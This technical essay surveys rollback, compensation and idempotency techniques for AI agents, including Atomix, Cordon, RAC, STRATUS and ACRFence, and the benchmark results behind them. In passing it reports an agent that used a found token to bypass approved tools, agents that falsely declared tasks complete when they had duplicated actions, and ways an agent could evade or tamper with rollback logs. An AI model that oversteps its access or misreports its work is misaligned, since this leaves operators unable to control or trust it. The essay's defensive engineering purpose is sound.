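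Their solution, the saga, splits a long task into short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits and releases its locks immediately. A programmer writes a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each step that the system may have to undo. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

- the whole task runs: T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
- the task stops after step j, and the system undoes the completed steps in reverse order: T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

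A compensating transaction reverses a step's own effect and keeps changes made by others since then. For example, a saga adds one reservation to a flight that already has 40. Three other customers then book seats, bringing the total to 44, before the saga fails. Restoring the old count of 40 would wipe out those three valid reservations. The compensating transaction subtracts one instead, leaving 43.

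A saga does not always have to roll back to the start. If the program saved its state after step 3 and failed after step 5, the system can run the compensating actions C₅ and C₄ and then try step 4 again.

Because a saga releases locks early, other programs can see its unfinished work. Another customer might find the flight full and go elsewhere an hour before the saga fails and the seat is released. Garcia-Molina and Salem also note that the system needs the compensating programs after a crash, so it has to store them as reliably as the data.

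### How a confirmation email breaks the scheme

Travel is still the standard example of a saga. Restate, a company whose software runs long processes, uses the booking of a flight, a car and a hotel in its documentation. If an agent books the flight and hotel but cannot find a car, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller may have to pay a cancellation fee, but no longer has bookings for a trip that won't happen.

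The agent might also email the traveller's client to confirm the arrival time. If it does this before the car rental fails, the system has no compensating action that removes the email from the client's inbox. It can send a correction, but the client may already have arranged a meeting based on the original arrival time.

The software around the agent has to hold the email back until the other steps are done. A programmer who writes out the steps in advance can put the email last, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes and may send the email right after booking the flight. It may also try two itineraries in parallel and send a confirmation for each.

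### Atomix: holding effects until a task can settle

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this and runs between the agent and its tools. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that identifies the resources a call uses, such as a particular hotel booking, and classifies the call's effect.

| Effect class | Example | When the tool runs | If the task fails |
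|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, possibly at a cost | A refundable booking | At once | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| Bufferable | A change to a local file | When the task commits | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | An email or bank transfer | When the task commits | Atomix discards the call |

In the trip example, the process goes like this:

1. The agent books the flight, hotel and car. Atomix lets these calls through immediately, and the agent receives the real confirmations.
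2. The agent sends the email. Atomix holds it and replies that the message is in a queue.
3. Once every call has finished or stopped, the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, seals the task. Nobody can add anything to a sealed task, and Atomix aborts it if a late call tries to.
4. Atomix waits until no earlier task is still working on any resource that this one read or changed.
5. It checks that the information the agent read is still current. The operator can add another check here, such as a spending limit.
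6. If all is well, Atomix commits the task, which makes the bookings final and sends the email. If anything has failed, it cancels the bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

The waiting rule in step 4 keeps agents from acting on each other's unfinished work. Each task T has a number e(T), with later tasks getting higher numbers, and each resource r has a marker called its frontier. Atomix commits T only if

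frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

For instance, the orchestrator can raise a resource's frontier to 8 only when every task numbered below 8 that uses the resource has committed or aborted. If task 5 is changing the dates of a hotel booking and task 8 is meant to cancel it, task 8 has to wait even if its agent finishes first. If task 5 then commits the new dates, the information task 8 read is out of date, so Atomix aborts task 8 and restarts it. Tasks that use other hotels don't have to wait. However, an agent that hangs can hold up every other task that needs the same booking until the orchestrator stops waiting for it.

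### How Atomix performed

Mohammadi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a lost reply. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving stray effects, duplicates or failed compensations.

In a separate test, the researchers made 500 tasks fail when each had an email that should not be sent. A third test combined faults, irreversible messages and four agents competing for the same orders. The researchers wrote their own versions of the alternative methods, so these figures do not measure any commercial product.

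| Method | Clean success with 30% faults | Invalid emails sent, of 500 | Clean runs in the combined test, 30% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 65% |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 200 | 25% |
| Saga compensation | 7% | 400 | 24% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 | 63% |
| Locks, log and rollback | 3% | 0 | 24% |
| No transactions | 0% | 500 | 17% |

Checkpoint replay restores the agent's saved state and reruns the steps. It completed 16 of the 30 tasks cleanly and Atomix completed 17, a statistical tie. The two also tied in a larger comparison of 114 runs per method, where Atomix scored 59% and replay scored 54%. Six other methods scored between 0 and 7%.

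Replay did much worse when emails were involved because repeating the steps could resend a message. Atomix sent none of the 500 invalid emails and all 500 valid ones in a matching test. Try-confirm-cancel, in which each service makes a provisional booking and later confirms or cancels it, also sent no invalid emails and nearly matched Atomix in the combined test. It needed about 50 lines of code per tool in these experiments, compared with 17 for Atomix, so the main advantage of Atomix over this older technique may be convenience.

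The benefit also depends on whether faults are independent or come in bursts. With a 10% chance of an independent fault on each call, Atomix succeeded on 73% of tasks and the agent without transactions on 27%. When faults came in bursts of three, at an overall rate of about 12%, the success rates were 67% and 60%. Real outages often affect several calls in a row, so a company might see a smaller improvement than the results for independent faults suggest.

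At the 30% fault rate, the method using locks, a log and rollback came within nine percentage points of Atomix on WebArena, which tests work on websites, and within five on OSWorld, which tests work in desktop programs. The very large gap in the retail test therefore does not appear in every kind of work.

Atomix cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions both happen. If it sends an email and the bank then rejects a transfer, it cannot unsend the email. Atomix retries the transfer, and if that fails, it stops and records which action went through. The prototype also runs as a single process on one machine, so nobody has shown that its ordering rule works across a large company's servers.

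### Cordon: checking the task as a whole

Atomix leaves it to the operator to decide whether a task's results are acceptable, while Cordon makes that check central. In an example from Chen, Dong and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message for the on-call engineers. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key.

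Cordon keeps the agent's file changes in a shadow state, a separate version of the workspace that the agent can read but nobody else sees. It holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce later ones, so it can trace the Slack message back through the summary to the logs containing the key. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the changes, the messages and their origins against the user's request, the agent's permissions and company policy. It then applies the file changes and sends the messages, discards them all, or asks a person to approve a particular action.

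This also makes mass deletion easier to catch. In one test, a cleanup command tried to delete many files in a folder the agent was allowed to change, which an ordinary sandbox would permit. Cordon held the deletions, detected that they exceeded the policy's limit, and discarded them before any real files were deleted.

The researchers built 45 workflows that each contained a risk, such as a leaked secret, a change to a sensitive file or a mass deletion. Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences, including prompt filters, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected the other five only after the damage was done.

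These results show that checking a whole task can reveal problems that are hard to see in a single call. Cordon's developers chose the workflows and the policies, so the results don't establish that it would catch every risk a company faces. All 45 workflows also contained a risk, so a system that blocked everything would have had the same score.

Two tests on harmless tasks suggest that Cordon does not block everything. Agents completed 90% of a set of τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and they completed every task in a command-line set both with and without it. These completion rates do not measure how often Cordon interrupted someone for approval. In the risky workflows, approving every flagged action raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

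*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to smaller pieces of work. Its data-analysis agent explores the data, runs code and checks the result. If the check fails, the system keeps that attempt out of the agent's memory and the files that later steps use. This should stop a bad intermediate result from spreading. However, the check relies partly on the model's confidence, so it could still pass a result that the model is wrongly confident about.

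### Two systems that compensate after a failure

Atomix and Cordon both delay some effects. Other systems mostly let the agent act and clean up afterwards.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to teams of agents. It pairs each operation with a compensating one and records which operations depend on others, and under what conditions. If a flight booking fails, the system uses this record to find and cancel the hotel and train bookings that depended on the flight. Separate agents check the work, because Chang and Geng consider a language model unreliable at finding its own errors.

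*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) handles most of the recovery without the language model. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If that also fails, ordinary code goes through the log backwards and undoes each completed call. RAC then reports what happened to the agent, which decides what to do next.

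To undo a flight booking, RAC must identify "cancel flight" as the tool that reverses "book flight" and supply the booking's confirmation number. A developer can specify both the tool and its input in the agent's settings, or the booking tool's maker can name the cancelling tool in the booking tool's description. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to work it out, which brings back some of the risk the design is meant to avoid.

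Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an agent built in LangGraph, a common framework, with no added recovery system. The first four rows below use τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark. The last three use problems the researchers wrote, with failures the instructions did not mention.

| Test | RAC | SagaLLM | LangGraph agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, success | 97% | 97% | 82% |
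| Retail, success | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Telecoms, success | 99% | 100% | 45% |
| Telecoms, task completed | 99% | 2% | 1% |
| Machines that break down temporarily | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Machines that break down permanently | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings fails | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

An agent could be counted as successful on τ²-bench if it handed the customer to a person and left no side effects. SagaLLM did this in nearly all the telecoms tasks, while RAC completed them. The difference is real, though handing over is sometimes the right choice.

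The comparison with SagaLLM has a large caveat, because the published SagaLLM code did not run properly and Perera and colleagues modified it themselves after its developers did not reply. RAC's result on one planning problem also differs between their tables, with three successes in three attempts in one table and one in three in another. With only three attempts per problem, either result could be luck. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all the systems failed the flight-booking problem every time.

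Compensation can itself get out of control, as it did in one SagaLLM run. With a machine permanently broken and the usual limits removed, the system kept making new plans and undoing the old ones. It used five million tokens and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. In a live system, those actions could have been cancellations with fees. Operators should therefore limit the number of compensating actions, as they would an agent's other calls.

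### STRATUS: undoing to try again

STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. It uses rollback for a different purpose, undoing a failed repair so that it can try another from a clean start.

It measures how bad the situation is with a severity score:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Before a repair, STRATUS records the current state. One agent then runs up to 20 commands while no other agent may change anything. If the score has not risen by the end, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands from last to first.

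The severity score may rise during a repair. In one example from the STRATUS paper, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 while a service is offline, but severity falls to 11 when the service returns, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. A faulty upgrade raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems on the AIOpsLab benchmark when it could undo failed repairs and try again. It solved only three when it could retry without undoing them, and two with a single attempt. The sample is small, but the results suggest that retrying is far more useful when the failed repair is undone first.

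The researchers also tested STRATUS on 18 problems from another benchmark, ITBench, and it solved half. In eight of the 18, however, the artificial faults disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected programs. The researchers acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults, such as broken hardware or a wrong setting.

The guarantee that a repair won't make things worse also covers only what the score measures. If a command deleted old customer records that no alert monitored, the score would stay the same and STRATUS would keep the change. As a separate defence, STRATUS refuses any command it cannot undo, or replaces it with a safer one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen, Pan and colleagues concede that the rules for identifying irreversible commands may miss some.

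### When a tool has no known undo

Unlike STRATUS, RAC assumes that a tool has no side effects if it cannot find a compensating action for that tool. In the trip example, it would cancel the hotel and flight, find nothing that reverses the email, and report a complete rollback even though the client would still expect the traveller.

Perera and colleagues defend the assumption because many harmless operations have no opposite, and an agent that stopped with an error when it could not "unprint" a line of text would be useless. They add that no compensation system can help with a side effect that has no compensating action.

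They are right that RAC can't undo the email, but RAC could still avoid treating it as harmless. A tool may have no undo because it changes nothing or because nobody can reverse what it does. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings, 333 tools changed nothing and 115 were irreversible. If RAC treated both groups as harmless, it would be wrong about roughly a quarter of the tools, and those would be the most dangerous ones.

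It would be better to check whether a tool only reads data before looking for a tool that reverses it. RAC could let printing and searches through, and require approval for any other call with no known undo. If that caused too many interruptions, it could at least list those calls as unresolved in its rollback report. Atomix does this with effects it fails to compensate for, so the operator knows that someone still has to phone the client. Perera and colleagues suggest letting the user decide whether a tool has side effects or having a language model judge, but leave both to future work.

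RAC's rollback can also stop partway, because the published algorithm ends the process and reports an error if a compensating action fails. If the hotel refused the cancellation, the flight would stay booked until a person dealt with it. Going on to cancel the flight would often be safe, but not if that cancellation depended on the hotel's.

### What rollback systems depend on

All these systems need the agent's calls to pass through them. Cordon can discard a file change only if the agent made it in the shadow state, and RAC can reverse only the calls in its log. The agent at PocketOS found a token and contacted Railway directly. That request would have bypassed a rollback system attached only to the company's approved tools. Cordon might have stopped it if the agent had used a shell command, because Cordon's sandbox blocks commands from accessing the network by default.

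The operator can make it harder for the agent to bypass the rollback system by keeping credentials in a broker that accepts calls only from that system. This works only if the agent cannot find credentials elsewhere.

The systems also need correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave emails the wrong effect class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid ones, more than checkpoint replay did. In another test, adapters listed too few of the resources a call used, which led to conflicting changes in 66 of 200 cases. Labelling is hard even for people who study it, as the disagreements over Waghmare and Sufi's ratings showed. An operator should therefore test each undo on a real tool, just as it tests a backup.

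There is little evidence from live services about how often these requirements hold. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on reliable computing, finds that the evidence for rollback and related practices comes mainly from software repositories and test environments. It finds only one study of agent applications in production.

Compensating actions also need working credentials. An operator who revokes the agent's access to stop the damage may remove the permission needed to cancel its bookings. The rollback system should therefore have its own identity, with permission to cancel and refund but not to make new purchases. It should keep its log where the agent cannot change it, because an agent that could edit the log could control what the system undoes.

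## When a restarted agent repeats its actions

After a crash or a rollback, an operator often restarts the agent from its last checkpoint. If the agent paid a bill after that checkpoint, its restored memory has no record of the payment, but the payee still has the money. The bill looks unpaid to the agent, so it may pay it again.

Researchers in distributed systems, where programs on several computers cooperate by exchanging messages, have long called this the output commit problem. Programs inside the system can all roll back together, but the system can't take back cash that a machine has already given a customer. So before the system lets an action reach the outside world, it has to save enough information to recover its own state. Zheng and colleagues point out that existing protections assume a restarted program will send the same request as before, but an agent may send a different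 one.

### A $500 transfer that happens twice

In their example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob:

1. The software saves a checkpoint just before the transfer.
2. The agent makes up a random reference number and sends the request. The bank pays Bob $500.
3. The agent contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed response, and the agent crashes.
4. The software automatically restores the checkpoint, in which the transfer has not happened yet.
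5. The agent makes up a new reference number and sends the request again. The bank finds no earlier payment with that number and pays Bob another $500.

The reference number is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if it receives the request again. If the second request had carried the same number as the first, the bank would have recognised the repeat. An ordinary program can save the number and reuse it, but here the model writes the whole request again, including the number. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output. The bank's records then contain two valid payments with different numbers, so an auditor may not spot the duplicate either.

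Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, an open model, and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten runs without a restore, so the restore caused the duplicates. However, the researchers placed each checkpoint just before the irreversible action, so the result does not show how often duplicates happen in ordinary use.

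They also collected bug reports and documentation for 12 agent frameworks and found problems with repeated or leftover side effects in all of them. For example, CrewAI users reported duplicate emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. No framework guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Some of the reported problems had causes other than a restore, so the survey is better evidence that duplicates are widespread than that checkpoints cause most of them.

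### Replaying an answer or starting a new branch

Zheng and colleagues propose a program called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that show what the call is for, such as the amount and the recipient.

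If the agent again tried to send $500 to Bob, ACRFence would return the bank's original response without contacting the bank. If the agent tried to send the money to Carol instead, ACRFence would block the call, show the earlier entry and require the agent to declare a new branch of the task. People sometimes rewind an agent because they want it to do something else, and declaring a branch allows for that.

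The researchers did not implement ACRFence, so their experiments confirm that the problem exists but don't test the remedy. The second model could miss a repeated action or mistake a new one for a repeat. For example, if Bob sent two separate invoices for $500, the model might treat the second payment as a repeat of the first. The log also has no answer to return if the agent crashes after the bank pays but before the bank's answer arrives.

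Tests in *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) show why the agent or its user has to declare a new branch explicitly. In LangGraph, Khan answered an approval request, returned to the same checkpoint and gave a different answer. LangGraph stored the second answer but acted on the first. When Khan repeated the test with two Claude models, this happened in all 40 runs with each model. Khan also proves that if nothing in a request distinguishes an accidental repeat from a deliberate new branch, no program can handle both correctly every time.

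### Approvals that become valid again

A checkpoint can contain a one-time approval that the agent has since used. Restoring the checkpoint brings the approval back, and a service that checks only whether an approval is genuine will accept it again. The service can prevent this by recording used approvals in a place that the agent's rollback does not affect. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, a service with such a record rejected every reused approval.

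*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes a ledger of this kind, which permits a limited number of actions per approval. The ledger alone cannot stop duplicates, because one permitted action may take several attempts. The service that performs the action must also recognise repeated attempts by their key.

A single approval can also trigger an action more than once without any rollback. Khan had 16 processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at the same moment, and the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten trials. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before doing any work. When two processes competed under this repair, the action ran only once in each of ten trials. The repair is off by default because inspecting a paused run would also claim its approval.

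### What frameworks do after a crash

Khan tested five frameworks as they stood in July 2026, mostly with simple scripted tasks instead of language models, and counted actions in a record kept outside the framework.

| Framework | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Did not repeat finished work after a planned pause, but did after a crash |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated finished work after a crash, although its documentation says it does not |
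| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeated earlier work in one common pattern, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Did not repeat actions when restored |

Moving a payment workflow from one framework to another could therefore introduce duplicates even if the workflow's logic stays the same. LangGraph's behaviour is especially easy to misjudge because a developer who tests only planned pauses will see no duplicates.

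CrewAI's internal state also didn't show the duplicate. The first step's action happened twice, but CrewAI had rebuilt its state from the beginning, so its counter showed the total expected from a single run. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the workflow's state looked correct, and an operator would have to check the payment service's records to find the duplicate.

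Khan also ran a similar task on DBOS, a system that stores the result of each completed step and reuses it after a restart. DBOS did not repeat the completed step, but it took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval. That delay would rarely matter when a person has already taken several minutes to approve a payment. However, Khan stopped the program after DBOS had stored the step's result, and a crash just before that point would be harder to handle.

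### Saving first or acting first

A crash between performing an action and saving a record of it can cause an error after the restart, whichever step comes first. For example, if an agent sends a payment and crashes before recording it, the restored agent may pay again. If it records the payment first and crashes before sending it, the restored agent may treat the payment as made and never send it.

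Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both acting before saving and saving before acting in *Safe to Resume?*. They used 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between the two steps. Acting first led to a wrong result in 90 workflows and saving first in 93. These rates are high because the researchers put every failure at the worst point. Only 2.3% of 1,735 runs of more ordinary benchmark tasks had unrecorded outside effects, but few of those tasks did anything outside the agent's own environment.

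E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud environments, saves an environment's files and memory together. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, this more complete checkpoint prevented mismatches inside the environment, such as a test result that remained after the code it referred to was gone, but it did not prevent mismatches with outside services.

Wu and colleagues recommend transactions, services that guarantee idempotency, or a lasting record of each outside effect. They also advise saving exact dates, versions and names in checkpoints. They found 1,357 phrases such as "now" and "current state" whose meaning could change between the checkpoint and the restart.

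### When only the confirmation goes missing

An agent can repeat an action even if it hasn't crashed. When a service completes an action but its confirmation never arrives (a lost acknowledgement), the agent sees the same timeout as it would if the request had never reached the service.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents recover from a lost acknowledgement. They ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with the acknowledgement lost. They assessed recovery only in pairs where the normal run succeeded, so that an agent's inability to do the task would not count as a failure to recover.

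The main study covered 2,880 pairs on 12 workflows, using two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Of the normal runs, 83.5% succeeded. When the normal run succeeded, the agent recovered from the fault in 46.7% of pairs, averaged over three recovery methods. Under the simplest method, in which software repeats a failed call up to three times, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate.

Adding idempotency keys helped only where the service checked them. Three of the 12 workflows used such a service, and with keys all three recovered every time without duplicates. Recovery rose from 65% to 100% for wire transfers and from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals. It stayed at 0% for renewing a service contract in a customer database, because the database ignored the key. Across all 12 workflows, recovery rose from 42.8% to 53.5% with keys, a difference that could be due to chance.

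Sah and colleagues repeated the study with two newer models.

| Measure | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without a fault | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| Recovery with simple retries | 21.1% | 21.9% |
| Trials with duplicates, simple retries | 65.6% | 51.3% |
| Recovery with keys, though only three of the 12 services checked them | 33.3% | 33.1% |

These low recovery rates are weak evidence about the models' judgement, because the retry method largely determined the outcome. When the researchers changed all 12 services to check keys, the newer models recovered in 97.2% of cases and produced no duplicates.

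In four workflows that changed several things in sequence, neither simple retries nor keys recovered any run that a fault had interrupted halfway. Checking the service before retrying recovered 25.9% of these runs, all in a cloud deployment where the agent could see which part had finished and had a way to complete the rest.

### Requests that arrive late

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) told nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to perform every action exactly once and let them decide what to do after an error. When an acknowledgement was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked the service before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of runs.

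The same six models produced duplicates in 56% of runs when the original request was merely slow. The agent typically checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original went through as well. The rate was 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra did better partly because it sometimes asked a person instead of retrying.

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless the agent knows how long a request can take. Suppose the agent's rule is to retry within time T if it finds no sign of the action, and the service's records lag behind events by λ. If the original request takes effect after a delay δ, and

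δ > T + λ,

then every check before the retry finds nothing, exactly as it would if the request had vanished. The agent retries, and both requests take effect. A longer T covers more cases, but the rule fails again whenever a request takes longer still.

In Li's simulation, with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a program that waited an hour before checking got the right result in 84% of runs and took about 50 minutes per run. When every service checked keys and software attached them automatically, 94% of runs got the right result, and each took a minute and a half. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key and from both retries for which the agent had invented a new key.

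An unreliable way to look up past actions can lead to more duplicates than having no way at all. When a service offered no lookup, the strongest models usually checked with a person, and duplicates occurred in 13% of runs. When a lookup was available, the models relied on its results, and duplicates occurred in about 30% of runs. The agent's own report is no safeguard, because agents declared the task complete in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

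Agents may also fail to use a key they already have. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave three GPT-5.6 models the correct key along with an invalid one. Two models always reused the correct key. The third, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in 39 of 40 trials when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". The software around the model should therefore choose the key.

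### What to do when the outcome is unknown

Before sending a request, the software should create one key for the intended action and save it with the exact request in a log that a rollback does not change.

The program should not recompute the key after a restart. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) derive the key partly from the time of the call, so a program that recomputed it an hour later could get a different one. Sah and colleagues derive theirs from the task and the contents of the call, so two intended payments of $500 to the same person within one task would share a key, and the service would make only one of the payments.

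If no answer arrives, the software should mark the action's outcome as unknown and hold off on automatic retries. In Li's tests, a program that retried every timeout and server error without telling the model cut the share of correct runs from 72% to 50%. Before deciding what to do next, the software should query the service and check for the complete result. For example, a customer record may exist even though the service never activated the account.

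| What the service reports | If it honours the original key | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The action is complete | Record the result and continue | Record the result and continue |
| The attempt ended without effect and cannot finish later | Send the saved request again with the same key | Send the saved request again |
| Nothing found, still running or no clear answer | Send the saved request again with the same key | Wait and query again, then ask a person |

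Liu and colleagues propose that a retry is justified only if the original idempotency key protects it or the service can prove that the first attempt is over and had no effect. The retry must repeat the original request exactly, because services such as Stripe reject a reused key if other details have changed. The key must also still be valid. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the service guaranteed to store keys for 24 hours, so an agent restarted after a weekend would have to rely on the service's records instead.

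If the service publishes a limit on how long a request can take, the agent can wait until that limit and any delay in updating the service's records have passed. If there is still no record of the action, the agent can retry it. Without a published limit, a person should contact the service. The procedure by Mansoor and colleagues reports failure when it runs out of checks, but the action may still have happened. It is safer to leave the outcome marked as unknown, so that neither the agent nor anyone else assumes the action is safe to repeat.

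In the $500 example, the restarted software would find a logged transfer with no recorded answer and query the bank using the original reference number. The bank would report the payment, and the agent could then request the receipt. If the bank found nothing, the software would resend the same request with the same number. Even if the first transfer had only been delayed, the bank would match the two requests and pay Bob once.

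## Reconciling records after a rollback

A rollback can do damage even when it restores the earlier records perfectly. People keep working after an agent makes a mistake, and the restored copy lacks whatever they have added since. It also doesn't match records that the rollback left unchanged, such as a bank's list of payments. Operators can keep the later work by undoing only the agent's changes, which engineers call selective undo. They can resolve the remaining mismatches through reconciliation, using independent evidence of what happened.

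*AI Resilience Part 5*, a post by the backup software vendor HYCU, gives an example of both problems. An agent wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity. The planning system then recalculates the quarterly forecast, and another program reassigns staff. By the time the sales team notices an hour later, the account executive has added information about an important customer meeting to the same record. Restoring the old record may erase that update, but correcting only the record may leave the forecast and the staffing plan wrong.

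### When an exact restore destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. Whole-file restoration puts back a copy saved before the edit. A guard does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since the edit. A three-way merge compares the file as it was before the edit, just after it and now, which lets it remove the agent's changes and keep later ones.

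| After the agent's edit | Whole-file restoration | Guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Restored the file | Restored the file | Restored the file |
| Someone changed a separate paragraph | Erased the later work | Left the file for a person to fix | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later work |
| Someone changed the same line | Erased the later work | Left the file for a person to fix | Left the file for a person to fix |

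Each result was the same in all four versions of the file, but the versions differed only in their characters and line endings, so their agreement is not much stronger evidence than a single test. The later edits were complete before the undo began, so the tests did not cover what would happen if a colleague were typing during the restore.

A merge can also produce text that makes no sense. Suppose an agent changes a price in a contract from $500 to $50, and a colleague then adds a paragraph asking for a 10% deposit of $5. The merge would restore the $500 price and keep the $5 deposit.

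Git's undo command can remove the wrong change. In one test, a contributor committed after the agent did, so going back by one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file stayed on disk. A guard prevented this by checking which commit was the latest and leaving the decision to a person. In another test, the agent committed in the middle of a merge. Undoing that commit restored the files but not the markers Git uses to track an unfinished merge.

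In an experiment with the SQLite database, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared its state before the agent acted with its state after the undo would have passed. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test should check separately that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work survives.

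They had better results with changes to individual values. Their reverse command restored the old value only if the row still contained what the agent had written. If an agent had changed a price from $80 to $8, for instance, the command would restore $80 only where the price was still $8. This worked when someone had since changed a different row, and it left the newer value in place when someone had changed the same row.

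This method can't detect a later write that sets the same value. If a colleague had deliberately set the price to $8 after the agent did, the row would look untouched and the command would overwrite the colleague's decision. A version number that increases with every write would reveal the second write.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, took a different approach with an email server. They restored the whole system and then put the later work back. A program between the users and the server recorded each request, such as delivering or deleting a message. Recovery had three steps:

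1. Rewind: the operator restores the entire system, including the operating system, to its state before the mistake.
2. Repair: the operator fixes the cause, such as a badly configured spam filter.
3. Replay: the program sends the recorded requests to the repaired server.

Replaying requests can recover work that copying the server's data cannot. If the faulty filter had discarded a message, the message would be missing from the server's data, but the recorded delivery would still include its full text. The repaired server could replay that delivery and handle the message correctly.

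The requests have to identify messages in a way that still works after the rewind. Email programs often refer to a message by its position in a folder, so "delete message 12" could remove the wrong one after a repair. Brown and Patterson gave every message a permanent identifier and translated each request into those identifiers before saving it.

Replay can also change something a user has already seen, so the program compares what each user first saw with what the repaired server returns. If a message has changed or disappeared, the program puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If the user deleted a message after reading a version that has since changed, the program cancels the deletion and tells the user, because the user might have kept the new version.

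When the server rejected a message, the system immediately told the sender that delivery had failed and that it would keep trying, typically for four hours. An operator who fixed the server in that time could still deliver the message. Once the system had sent the final rejection, it would not deliver the message, because the sender might already have acted on it.

In a test that simulated 10,000 users, the rewind took 590 seconds. The storage device's built-in restore took eight seconds, but the operator could not reverse it. Replay handled 8.8 requests a second, while users generated up to 6.7, so replaying an hour of the busiest traffic would take about 46 minutes. The log would take up an estimated 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users. Brown and Patterson did not test whether the system helped real operators recover.

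The method also rolls back every user's mailbox, even if the mistake affected only one. Users can read their mail but cannot change anything until the replay finishes.

### Re-running only what the mistake affected

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, built a more selective system called Retro. It repairs a Linux computer after an attacker has broken in, using a log of which programs read and changed which files. An administrator identifies the attacker's first action, and Retro does the rest:

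1. It restores the files that the action changed and removes the action from the history.
2. It looks for later actions that used those files.
3. It checks whether the repair changed the information each action relied on. If not, it keeps the original result.
4. Otherwise, it runs the action again with the corrected information, then checks everything that used the new result.

For example, suppose an attacker adds an account to the password file and Alice later logs in. The login program reads the altered file, but Alice's own entry has not changed, so Retro keeps her session. In one test where an attacker changed a password, this check reduced the number of processes to repair from 430 to one. When the attacker had replaced the login program itself, Retro had to repair 530 processes with or without the check, because every later login depended on the false program.

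Retro recovered from all ten attacks in the tests. Kim and colleagues say in their summary that six recoveries needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo work by hand. But their detailed results seem to show only five that needed no help.

Keeping the log made programs take 35% to 127% longer to run on a single processor core, and the log grew by 4 to 150 GB a day. But repairs could be quick. Removing the effects of one extra line in a file took 0.3 seconds, or 4.7 seconds when the log was 10,000 times as large.

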